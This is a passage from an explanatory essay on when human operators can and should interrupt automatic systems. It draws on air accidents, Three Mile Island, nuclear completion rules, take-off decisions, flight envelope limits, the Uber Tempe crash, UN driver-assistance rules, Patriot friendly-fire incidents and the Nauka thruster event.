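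The group's members came from Boeing, Airbus, airlines, a pilots' union, the FAA and universities. They knew the equipment well, though some had a stake in whether design or training was blamed. Their review covered errors and malfunctions in general, so it can't provide the missing figure of how often pilots stop an automatic action when they should.

### Five ways for an interruption to fail

The four cases are too few to show which failures are most common, but they show that pilots fail to stop automatic actions for several different reasons. The last column shows whether the obvious remedy, a more prominent stop button for the function, would have helped.

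| Why the interruption failed | Clearest case | Would a more prominent stop button have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The crew did not know the function existed | SAS 751 | Perhaps, if its label had alerted them to the function |
| The crew did not see it act | SAS 751 | Not without a clearer sign that the throttles were moving |
| The crew could not find the control | Lufthansa 1829 | Yes, if they had recognised which function was acting |
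| The crew had no time | Qantas 72 | No, because the command was over in less than two seconds |
| The crew stopped it only briefly | Both 737 MAX accidents | Only if it kept MCAS off and left the electric trim working |

The categories overlap. The SAS pilots belong in two of them, and learning about ATR would have made them more likely to notice the throttles moving. The Ethiopian crew found a control that could have stopped MCAS for the rest of the flight, but using it made the aircraft harder to bring back into balance. Investigators also classify such failures with hindsight. The Lufthansa pilots could not have known from the cockpit that they needed a way to switch off an air data unit.

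In three of the four cases, false angle-of-attack data triggered the unwanted action. The automation responded roughly as it should have if the data had been true. Pilots can't see the angle of attack from the cockpit, so they had to infer the error from conflicting instruments or from how the aircraft moved. A computer that compares sensors can detect such an error faster, but it can also discard the only correct sensor, as it did on the Lufthansa flight. The ground technicians worked out the mistake only after looking at the three readings together, nearly 50 minutes after the aircraft began to descend.

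## When is it safer to prevent interruption?

The SAS and 737 MAX crews failed to stop automatic functions that were doing harm. People also stop sequences that should continue, which is the most serious objection to a right to interrupt. Operators did this at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, during the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power.

### How operators turned down the cooling at Three Mile Island

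Shortly after four in the morning on 28 March, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but its fuel kept producing heat, at first about 6% of the normal amount, so water had to keep covering the fuel in the core.

Pressure in the cooling system had risen, and a relief valve had opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for two hours and 22 minutes.

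Two minutes into the accident, falling pressure automatically started the high-pressure injection pumps, which added about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. This was the right response to a leak. Within about three minutes, the operator Edward Frederick shut down one pump and reduced the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

In the first 100 minutes, the cooling system lost about 32,000 gallons, an average of 320 a minute. The pumps could have replaced three times that amount at full flow, but at the reduced rate they replaced less than a third of the lost water. The water level fell and the core partially melted. Investigators concluded that full injection would have prevented the core damage even with the valve stuck open. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the small release of radioactivity had no detectable health effects.

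### Why stopping seemed right

The operators were watching the plant closely and acted quickly, but the most prominent instrument readings matched a different fault, in which the system had too much water.

| What the operators had to go on | What they inferred | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| The relief valve's light indicated "closed" | The valve had shut | The light showed only that the valve had received the command to close |
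| The water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the system's pressure, was high and rising | The whole system had plenty of water | The water was expanding, and steam forming in the reactor later pushed more of it into the tank |
| No gauge showed the water level in the reactor vessel | The core was covered as long as the pressurizer was full | The core was on its way to being uncovered |

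The vessel had no gauge because it was always full in normal operation. The pressurizer normally holds a cushion of steam above its water, and operators had learned never to let it fill completely, or "go solid", because that makes pressure hard to control and may damage the equipment. Frederick later said the rising level had convinced him that "we were soon going to have a solid system".

The instruments also showed pressure falling while the temperature stayed constant, which should have alerted the crew to a leak. But more than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. They had never practised for this kind of accident because their simulator could not reproduce it.

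Another crew had already made the same mistake in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. Operators there also cut back the injection, apparently because the pressurizer level was rising. The mistake did no serious harm because the reactor was running at only 9% power and the crew isolated the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned that the same event at full power could damage the fuel, but nobody passed clear instructions to other plants. Crews with the same training and instruments can all wrongly interrupt the same action, so a second operator in the room is not much protection against this mistake.

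Operators had also seen injections that the plant did not need. NRC's *Issue 8* describes a high rate of unnecessary injections in reports from 1969 to 1980, particularly at plants by two manufacturers, one of which built the reactor at Three Mile Island. At that company's plants, operators used to start injection pumps by hand after a reactor shutdown to restore the pressurizer level. This probably made the pumps seem more like an everyday tool than a sign that the core was in danger.

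Stopping an unnecessary injection was sometimes sensible. At Salem-1 in New Jersey, operators ended unwanted injections after two to four and a half minutes, according to the NRC's *IE Circular No. 78-05, Inadvertent Safety Injection During Cooldown* (1978). Their supplier had told them that the plant could take 50 injections of cold water without excessive stress on the nozzles. One more would have used at most a fiftieth of that allowance, while stopping a necessary injection could destroy the reactor.

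### What the regulator told operators to do

NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, required plants to review their procedures and training so that operators would not override automatic safety actions. Nine days later, NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979) allowed an exception if continuing the automatic action would make the plant unsafe, such as by threatening the reactor vessel. Cold water at high pressure can crack a hot steel vessel, so injecting it for too long can be dangerous. A week after that, NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05B* (1979) added the same exception to the original instruction.

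In Bulletin 79-06A, the NRC also directed operators to close a backup valve by hand if the relief valve stuck open. Closing the backup valve would have ended the leak at Three Mile Island.

The regulator therefore wanted operators to intervene less in one system and more in another. If designers had locked the crew out of the controls, the pumps would have kept the core covered, but nobody could have closed the backup valve.

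The exception also leaves the hardest judgement to the operators. Frederick cut the flow because he thought too much water would endanger the plant, and a rule that permits overrides for the plant's safety will not stop an operator who sincerely believes this. The example of the vessel makes the rule stricter, because operators can check the temperature and pressure against known limits.

### Protective actions that run to completion

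Nuclear engineers also build a restriction on interruption into the equipment. Clause 5.2 of IEEE 603, an international engineering association's standard for nuclear safety systems, requires a protective action to run to completion once it has started. An operator must then take deliberate action to return the system to normal. NRC's *DG-1442* explains that federal regulations incorporate the 1991 edition of the standard, which gives the rule legal force.

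Suppose a sensor detects dangerously low pressure, and a valve that takes 20 seconds to close begins to move. After five seconds, the reading briefly returns to normal. If the valve followed the sensor, it would reopen, and it might keep opening and closing when it needed to be shut. Under the completion rule, it finishes closing and stays closed until the operator decides to reopen it.

The rule restrains the automation as well as the operator, because a flickering signal cannot cancel the action either. It also avoids the half-finished states that make stopping a cockpit checklist risky. An operator who objects to the valve action after five seconds has to wait 15 more before regaining control of the valve. That delay is a real drawback if the action was wrong, but it is short.

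LOAT has no exact grade for this arrangement. The operator may be able to see every step, as at D6, but cannot stop the sequence before it ends, as at D8.

"Completion" is easy to define for a valve or for control rods, which drop into the core under gravity in an emergency and stop the chain reaction. It is harder to define for cooling, which may have to continue for hours. If completion means that the pumps have reached full flow, the rule would not have prevented the mistake at Three Mile Island, because the pumps were already delivering water. Keeping them on required a further rule about when an operator may turn them down.

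The idea is also older than the accident. A 1971 standard, which NRC (1999) quotes, defined a protective function as including the "initiation and completion of the protective action". Even specialists disagreed about what the later rule implied. Heil (1986) reports in *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action* that, during the vote on the 1980 edition of IEEE 603, some questioned whether the requirement for deliberate operator action meant that the automation could not end its own operation. The committee revised the text to clarify this.

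### Take-offs with no time left to decide

A nuclear operator can often wait for an action to finish and then think, but a pilot whose aircraft develops a fault during take-off can't. Stopping is safe only while enough runway remains, so crews calculate a speed called V1, the highest speed at which the pilot should take the first action to stop. Above V1, crews normally continue the take-off, even with a failed engine.

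V1 is in effect the deadline for interrupting a takeoff. The throttles and brakes still work above that speed, but under the procedure pilots are not supposed to use them to stop. According to Code7700's *Abort Authority*, at least one large US airline requires the crew to finish saying "V1" by the time the aircraft reaches that speed. That way, a pilot waiting for the call doesn't decide to stop too late.

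In 2000, the systems engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki analysed who should make this decision when the information is uncertain. He concluded that the pilot and the computer should trade authority depending on the situation, and that the computer should have it when no time remains for a human to decide.

An invented example shows why. V1 is 140 knots, the aircraft gains four knots a second, and the pilot needs three seconds to understand a warning and decide. If the warning comes at 100 knots, the pilot has ten seconds before V1 and can spend a few of them checking whether it is false. If it comes at 136 knots, the pilot has one second. By the time the pilot decides, the aircraft is at 148 knots, has travelled about 150 metres since V1, and has nearly 12% more energy for the brakes to absorb. A computer that decides in a tenth of a second can still stop in time. The same timing condition applies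 to a stop button when stopping becomes unsafe after a certain point.

Giving the computer authority here conflicts with Billings's principle that automation should be subordinate to the pilot. But a pilot who needs three seconds to make a decision and has only one can exercise little authority anyway. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, extended the idea to other systems, as an alternative to fixing in advance which jobs people do and which machines do.

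His conclusion is a mathematical result, so it holds for real take-offs only if the computer can judge the situation well enough. That is doubtful for many faults. OPSGROUP's *Go/No-Go* reports that pilots mostly practise rejecting take-offs for engine problems, but that these have caused fewer than a quarter of high-speed rejections. Sensors can detect a failed engine fairly easily, but they might not detect that an aircraft has become impossible to control.

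Flight Safety Foundation describes an incident in which the nose of a Boeing 737 began to lift by itself and move from side to side just after the captain called V1. The first officer stopped the take-off because he believed the aircraft was unsafe to fly. It came to rest undamaged, 500 metres from the end of a 3,000-metre runway, but the outcome might have been different on a shorter one. The Dutch investigators neither faulted nor condoned his decision.

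Other late rejections are harder to defend. The Honourable Company of Air Pilots' *Safety Briefing Note 17 Rejected Takeoffs* describes a 737 captain who in 2020 took control and stopped above V1 because of wind shear, which company procedures specifically ruled out as a reason. In a 2021 case, the captain of an Airbus A320 stopped after the first officer had unconsciously begun to raise the nose. The nose came down hard and damaged the landing gear. Nobody noticed the damage, and the resulting faults forced a later crew to turn back.

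Airlines and manufacturers can prevent needless stops more simply by giving pilots fewer reasons to stop. SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff* explains that many modern aircraft hold back non-critical alerts during the high-speed part of the take-off. Procedures usually allow pilots to reject a take-off at high speed only for a major failure, such as an engine fire, or for something the captain considers equally serious. The pilot can still stop the take-off but is less likely to do so because of a minor fault.

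Inagaki also concluded that conventional warnings do not effectively reduce accidents from rejected take-offs. After a warning that identifies a fault, the pilot must still work out whether to stop. A direct instruction to stop or continue would remove that step, much as TCAS issues an instruction to climb instead of only alerting pilots to a nearby aircraft.

### Limits that pilots can and cannot push through

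Authority over take-off passes between pilot and machine within seconds, but some limits apply throughout a flight. Computers can keep an aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads at which it can fly safely, whatever the pilot commands. This differs from an automatic sequence, but it raises the same question of whether the person or the machine should have final authority.

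Airbus uses hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed while the system is working normally. Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023) explains that electronic flight controls let the company protect all the critical limits of its airliners, starting with the A320 in 1988. Boeing has used soft limits since the 777, an approach that Airways' *Airbus flight laws* sums up as "command, don't constrain". The controls get heavier and warnings appear near the edge of the flight envelope, but the pilot can still exceed the limits.

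Airbus and Boeing control systems differ less than many people think. The Marginal Revolution blog post *More on the difference between Airbus and Boeing control systems* (2013) points out that both companies' aircraft resist a stall and reduce thrust when they fly too fast. Airbus aircraft have slightly more of these functions, which act slightly earlier. They also limit the g-load, the force on the aircraft as a multiple of its weight.

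The best argument for a hard limit is that it lets the pilot use all the available performance without judging where it ends. To avoid a mountain, an Airbus pilot can immediately pull the stick fully back without breaking the aircraft. A pilot with a soft limit has to find the limit by feel, and may stop short of it or exceed it. Flight Deck Friend's *Airbus vs Boeing Differences in Design Philosophy* links the Airbus philosophy to the large share of accidents that involve human error.

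The argument for soft limits is that an aircraft is usually stronger than its official limit. Airliners must withstand 2.5g, and engineers add a safety factor of 1.5, which gives 3.75g. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (1999) quotes Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who worked for the US pilots' union. He accepted that loads above about 3.8g might damage the structure, but said the structure "is more severely compromised by terrain impact". He and other pilots wanted to be able to use the extra margin when the alternative was a crash.

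The margin can be worth having. Assuming a constant load and a shallow climb, an aircraft in a two-second pull-up rises about 29 metres above its original path at 2.5g and about 54 metres at 3.75g. But a wing can produce such loads only at high speed. The maximum g-load before a stall is the square of the ratio of the aircraft's speed to its stalling speed, so 3.75g requires nearly twice the stalling speed. On approach, at about 1.3 times the stalling speed, the wing stalls at 1.7g, before reaching either company's g-limit, so protection against stalling matters much more there.

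Supporters of soft limits also cite a China Airlines Boeing 747SP that fell out of control over the Pacific in 1985. The crew used the extra margin, pulling well over 2.5g to recover, but the dive followed a roll that a hard limit on bank angle might have prevented. The case therefore supports a soft limit on g-load more than soft limits in general.

Hard limits also depend on accurate sensor data. On Qantas 72 and Lufthansa 1829, false readings led the computers to push the nose down. A soft limit would let the pilot overpower the computer in such a case, if there is time. But it would protect less well against a frightened pilot, who may pull hard enough to override it by mistake.

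The aviation industry has not settled on either hard limits or soft limits as the standard. SKYbrary's *SE040* describes a safety programme that asked manufacturers to build protection against stalls, steep banks and uneven thrust into new aircraft, and accepted either kind.

### A sum for deciding whether to allow interruption

All these designs involve a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposed a way to compare such mistakes when deciding whether a person or a machine should detect a failure. The designer estimates how often each would miss a real failure, how often each would raise a false alarm, how likely a failure is, and how much good or harm each right or wrong decision would do. The designer then chooses the option with the better expected value, which is the average result over many cases.

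A simpler version can test whether a stop control is worth having. It needs five quantities:

- p, the chance that a sequence is wrong;
- h, the chance that the operator stops a wrong one;
- f, the chance that the operator stops a right one;
- M, the loss that a correct stop averts;
- S, the loss that a mistaken stop causes.

In an average run, correct stops save p × h × M and mistaken stops cost (1 − p) × f × S. The right to interrupt lowers the expected loss if

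p·h·M > (1 − p)·f·S.

Suppose 1% of sequences are wrong (p = 0.01), and the operator stops half of those (h = 0.5) and 2% of the right ones (f = 0.02). In 10,000 runs, the operator stops 50 of the 100 wrong sequences and 198 of the 9,900 right ones. The control is therefore worth having only if M, the loss a correct stop averts, is more than about four times S, the loss a mistaken stop causes (198 ÷ 50 = 3.96). If M is five times S, the control is worth having even though about four in five stops are mistakes.

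The next table varies the first three quantities. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Situation | p | h | f | M must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 4 × S |
| Automation that is wrong a tenth as often | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 40 × S |
| Automation that is often wrong | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.16 × S |
| A confused crew in the first minutes of an emergency | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 66 × S |
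| The same crew later, with clear information | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 1.2 × S |

The second row shows that the case for a stop control weakens as automation improves, unless operators also make fewer mistaken stops. The last two rows show why the nuclear rule delays human authority. If operators are confused at first and better informed later, an early stop does more harm than good on average, while a later one may help. But waiting also reduces M, because a wrong sequence has had longer to do harm.

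The sum also shows why frequent unnecessary injections did not justify letting operators stop injection whenever they chose. Suppose nine injections in ten are unnecessary, and operators stop all of those but also stop one in ten of the necessary ones. A 1979 estimate put the cost of the accident at Three Mile Island at at least $1 billion. If S is $1 billion, stopping an unnecessary injection would have to save more than $11 million to make up for the necessary ones stopped by mistake. A little stress on a nozzle costs far less than that, but a cracked reactor vessel could cost more, so the regulator's exception for the vessel makes sense.

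### What the sum leaves out

The model treats f and S as unrelated, but people are most likely to misjudge a situation when it is unfamiliar and dangerous. Suppose 99% of runs are routine, with a 1% chance of a mistaken stop that does one unit of harm. The other 1% are emergencies, with a 50% chance of a mistaken stop that does 1,000 units of harm. Multiplying the average f by the average S gives an expected harm of 0.16 units per run. Calculating the expected harm from each group separately and adding the two gives about five units, roughly 30 times as much. A designer who uses averages from routine runs could badly underestimate the danger of a stop control.

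It also has only two outcomes, stopping and not stopping, but Frederick reduced the injection without stopping it completely. A pilot who stops a checklist after three switches leaves the aircraft in a different state from one who stops after nine, so M and S change with every step.

Other effects fall outside a single run. A stop control can raise p by making designers less careful. Boeing, for example, justified weaker safeguards for MCAS partly by assuming that pilots would intervene. But removing the control may make operators distrust the system and switch it off before it is needed. The model also leaves out who bears the loss and who is responsible for it. Some people would want a veto over an irreversible action even if it made the average outcome slightly worse.

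The quantities h and f are the hardest to estimate, because real emergencies are rare and simulator crews usually expect something to go wrong. Errors in these estimates matter most when M and S are similar. When a mistaken stop could destroy a reactor and an unnecessary run causes a little wear, rough estimates of h and f are enough to show that the operator should have to wait.

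## What do cars, air defence and spacecraft add?

Pilots and reactor operators have years of training, as well as written procedures for many failures, but most drivers have neither. An air defence crew may have a minute to decide whether a blip is a missile or a friendly aircraft, and a spacecraft's operators may have no way to send it a command.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise, with the controls within easy reach. She could take over immediately by braking, steering or accelerating, or by pushing down a red knob. Uber's procedures told her to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake.

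NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data and camera footage to describe the last six seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Automation | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
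| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent and holds back braking | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Turns the wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The car detected the woman early enough but never recognised that she was walking across the road. Each time the software classified her differently, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it often treated her as a stationary object beside the car's path.

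Uber's engineers added the one-second delay deliberately because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the system waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took control. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the car could no longer avoid the collision after the delay, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

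This choice probably mattered a great deal. The car was travelling at 43 mph when the delay began and hit the woman at 39 mph. Braking at 7 metres per second squared for that whole distance would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. (This ignores the time brakes need to take effect, and Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up.)

Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are a best case.

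#### What the operator could have done

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The final alert came 0.2 seconds before the crash. An alert at the start of the delay would have come 1.2 seconds before it, which was still too late to summon a distracted operator if she needed three seconds again.

An operator watching the road would not have needed an alert. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the impact.

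She had learned that looking away usually did no harm. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. She had completed the route 73 times with the automation driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Those uneventful laps gave her little reason to expect trouble.

The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with complacency as contributing causes. Uber had originally put two people in each car. It removed the second after a tablet display simplified the operator's work, so nobody else was there to notice the phone. A camera filmed the operator throughout, but the company rarely checked the recordings.

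After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It also kept Volvo's braking available and allowed its own system to brake as hard as its limits permitted, even when braking could only make a collision less severe. The two braking changes are more dependable because they work even when both people in the car are looking elsewhere.

### Manoeuvres the driver confirms, and manoeuvres the car starts

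Ordinary drivers now supervise automation too. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets international vehicle rules, and UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers cars that steer and control their speed while the driver remains responsible. It took effect in September 2024 and divides manoeuvres, such as lane changes, into three kinds:

- In a driver-initiated manoeuvre, the driver tells the car to change lanes without being asked.
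- In a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the car proposes the lane change and waits. If the driver doesn't confirm, it stays in its lane.
- In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the car gives the driver enough notice to react and then changes lanes unless the driver intervenes.

Replacing requests for confirmation with notices turns management by consent into management by exception. A distracted driver who misses a request to confirm spends a little longer behind a lorry, but missing a notice is dangerous if the sensors have overlooked a motorcycle.

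After the driver confirms a manoeuvre, the car must still check that the path is clear and that the reason for the manoeuvre remains before starting it. This gives some protection to a driver who approves too quickly.

Drivers must be able to override the system safely at any time. They can do this with the steering wheel, brake, accelerator or transmission, and can correct the car's path without permanently ending the assistance. In LOAT's terms, this puts the confirmed and system-initiated manoeuvres closer to D3 and D5, where the human can modify the sequence, than to D4 and D6.

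The regulation requires manufacturers to allow for the driver's reaction time, including in the middle of a manoeuvre. It also forbids the assistance system from suppressing the car's emergency braking, which would have prohibited Uber's arrangement if the regulation had applied to the test car.

#### How the rules have changed

The 2024 text defined system-initiated manoeuvres but left the section for their detailed requirements empty. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists two sets of amendments since then. The first, in *UN R171* (2024), proposed letting the car start manoeuvres itself, dropping some requests for the driver to hold the wheel, or both. Countries adopted it but later voted 41 to none to remove references to system-initiated manoeuvres in case manufacturers misread them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the responsible task force had not yet proposed approving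 such manoeuvres.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a second set of amendments, which covers system-initiated manoeuvres away from highways and when the car doesn't ask the driver to hold the wheel, and strengthens driver monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that a UN committee adopted this set in June. Such amendments normally take effect at least six months after countries are notified, so these will probably not apply until about the start of 2027.

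The rules have therefore moved towards management by exception in less than two years. In January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's asked a similar question. The task force's chair, from Russia, replied that each set of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. This reply explains why the rules keep changing, but it isn't evidence that drivers can supervise the new manoeuvres. Norway's representative also worried that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

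#### What the car can tell about its driver

The case for allowing these manoeuvres depends heavily on driver monitoring. The car checks that the driver's hands are on the wheel, that their eyes are on the road, or both. It must not start a manoeuvre while warning the driver to pay attention, and it must come to a stop if the driver ignores the warnings.

This would probably have caught the Tempe operator, who looked away for several seconds at a time. It is less useful when a driver watches the road while thinking about something else. UNECE acknowledges that monitoring systems cannot directly detect that a driver's mind has wandered, and warns that drivers may supervise automation less closely as it improves.

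Crash records suggest that inattention is a problem. In 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. In 59 of 109 frontal crashes with enough data to judge, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds. At 45 mph, a car travels about 100 metres in that time, which is usually enough for an attentive driver to brake.

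Like accident reports on pilots, these records leave out the people who intervened in time, so we can't tell from them how often drivers fail to intervene. Experiments on partly automated driving also haven't established how often an ordinary driver would stop a bad lane change that the car had started by itself.

### What the driving levels leave for the driver

Regulators and manufacturers classify driving automation using six levels defined by SAE International, an engineering association. The levels run from 0, with no driving automation, to 5, with full automation. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver watches the road and intervenes. The cars covered by Regulation 171 are at level 2.

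Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, argue that level 2 automation leaves the driver an "incoherent set of leftover tasks". This is the problem Bainbridge described in process plants. The driver must watch for hazards the car may not recognise, decide when the automation is unsuitable, and take over the whole task at once if something goes wrong. The driver often can't see where the automation's abilities end, so even a careful person may not know when to step in.

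They compare this with working in a team of two in which only your colleague has the instructions. Your colleague may suddenly be unable to continue, and you must then finish the job immediately. If the team fails, it is your fault.

The comparison is good but slightly understates how prepared a level 2 driver is. The driver knows how to drive and can see the road, so is better prepared than someone who has never read the instructions. The comparison fits best when the danger is in the software, as when the Tempe car repeatedly discarded its record of where the pedestrian had been. The operator could see the pedestrian if she looked, but nothing on her tablet showed that the software was failing to track the pedestrian.

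Canellas and Haga also make a legal argument. Five days after the Tempe crash, Walter Huang died in a Tesla that hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. Tesla said the only possible explanation was that he had not been paying attention. Canellas and Haga reply that decades of research had made such inattention foreseeable. In their view, a company that could have foreseen a failure and taken precautions should not be able to place all the blame on the driver.

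The usual defence of SAE's levels is that they classify systems and were never meant to tell engineers how to build them. SAE describes its standard as a "logical taxonomy" that "imposes no requirements". As a classification, the levels can help settle who is responsible for what. At level 2 the driver must supervise throughout, while from level 3 upwards the automation may allow the driver to stop supervising. Regulation 171 uses the levels this way and says that using driver assistance does not transfer responsibility to the car.

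This helps buyers, who need to know whether it is acceptable to read in the driver's seat, and investigators, who need to know what the driver had agreed to do. But assigning someone a task does not make them able to do it. A manufacturer could make its car harder to supervise, for example by removing a display, without changing the car's level.

The levels also don't always describe the human's job clearly. SAE assigns them according to what the manufacturer intends the system to do, not how it performs. Uber intended its car to drive itself completely along mapped routes, which suggests a level well above 2. On the night of the crash, however, the operator had much the same duties as a driver at level 2. She would have learned little from the car's intended level about how closely she had to watch it.

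### Patriot crews who could have held their fire

Drivers can look out of the window, but the crew of a Patriot battery, a US ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, sit in a cabin and rely mainly on screens to see what is in the sky. In one mode the crew must approve each engagement, while in another the system engages certain threats automatically unless the crew stop it.

Patriots were involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March, one shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The next day, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that appeared to be targeting him, without injuring anyone. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

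#### The Tornado and the F/A-18

The UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, published in 2004, describes how the Patriot system misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The Patriot crew believed a missile was heading towards them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

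They had the power to refuse and a minute in which to do it, which is a long time for a cockpit checklist. But almost everything on their screens pointed to a missile. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. Their training had concentrated on recognising typical threats and hadn't prepared them well for false alarms.

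The F/A-18 case went wrong in a different way. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US defence official, describes how Patriot units kept their launchers on standby after the first shootdown so that the system couldn't fire by itself. When a false missile track appeared, a headquarters officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, but did not order anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it launched two missiles once the launchers were ready.

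Standby had been the only hold point, and the officer removed it without realising that the system would no longer wait for a decision. Oversight by consent and oversight by exception had both failed within two weeks. The people who fired on the Tornado approved the wrong action, and in the second shootdown people did not know that they had to stop one.

#### What the reviews found

In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a review of the Patriot system's performance. It considered the defence against Iraqi ballistic missiles a substantial success, but found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly and that units shared too little information about the airspace. It also found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had been trained to trust the software. Such a design suits a heavy missile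 attack, when people would be too slow, but Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were flying.

Mistakes were likely even at a low error rate. Coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights, and about 60 Patriot units were deployed, so the task force estimated that the units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. If the system and its crew wrongly engage one in a million, three million observations would produce three incidents on average. A crew could therefore go the whole war without seeing a false track, but if one appeared, they would have to recognise it within a minute.

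The task force wanted operators to have more involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support them. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied Patriot for decades, was more doubtful that involvement alone would help. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he blames automation that designers introduced without thinking enough about the job left to operators, and training that drilled crews in routines when they needed practice judging unclear situations. Tests before the war had shown that the system sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but the army had not dealt with the problem adequately.

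Hawley's argument explains the Tornado case better than a lack of control does, because the crew already had to approve the shot. With an extra approval button, the same people would have faced the same decision with the same false information. A crew that knew how often such tracks were wrong might have looked for other evidence or waited, although waiting would have been a serious risk if the missile had been real.

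#### What US policy requires

The 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve every shot. The word "appropriate" allows a missile defence system to fire automatically during an attack, because a person may have exercised judgement earlier by deciding where and when to switch it on.

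The directive defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon more specifically, as one whose operators can intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon fails. Operators therefore need enough time to intervene as well as the authority to do so. This would be hard to achieve in the F/A-18 case, where the people in charge apparently did not expect a launch.

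The directive also says that a weapon should end an engagement or request further instructions if it can't complete the engagement within the time and area its operators intended. This protects people from a weapon that exceeds those limits, but not from one that hits the wrong target within them. For example, a missile that quickly hits the aircraft it was fired at has stayed within its limits, even if the aircraft was misidentified.

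### A space station module that nobody could switch off

On 29 July 2021, the Russian laboratory module Nauka docked with the International Space Station. About three hours later, Nauka's thrusters fired without warning and turned the station out of position. Russian officials said a brief software failure had caused the module to carry out a command to move away from the station.

Flight controllers quickly noticed the space station drifting from its normal orientation. They knew Nauka's thrusters had to be shut down, but they couldn't do it. Zebulon Scoville, the NASA flight director on duty, told the *New York Times* that only a ground station in Russia could send the command, and that the space station would not pass over one for more than an hour. The seven people on board apparently had no switch to shut down the thrusters either.

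Instead, the controllers used thrusters on another Russian module and on a docked cargo ship to push in the opposite direction. Like the Lufthansa captain who held his sidestick back, they were resisting an automatic action they could not end. Nauka's thrusters stopped before the controllers could next send a command, possibly because they had run out of usable propellant. By then the station had turned about one and a half times. Controllers recovered its orientation in less than an hour, and NASA said the crew was never in immediate danger.

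The outcome depended partly on luck. The station turned slowly enough for controllers to respond, and other thrusters were available and strong enough to help. A faster rotation could have strained the structure or cut off communications for longer. If the station had depended entirely on the next ground contact, people could have interrupted only when a contact was scheduled.

#### NASA's rules on crew override

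NASA's human-rating requirements (NPR 8705.2) for spacecraft that carry people on its missions require that the crew can manually override higher-level software and automation, including automatic aborts and mode changes, as long as the override would not directly cause a catastrophe. They also call for remote control from outside the spacecraft where that would prevent a catastrophe. Nauka did not have to be certified under these rules because it was a Russian module.

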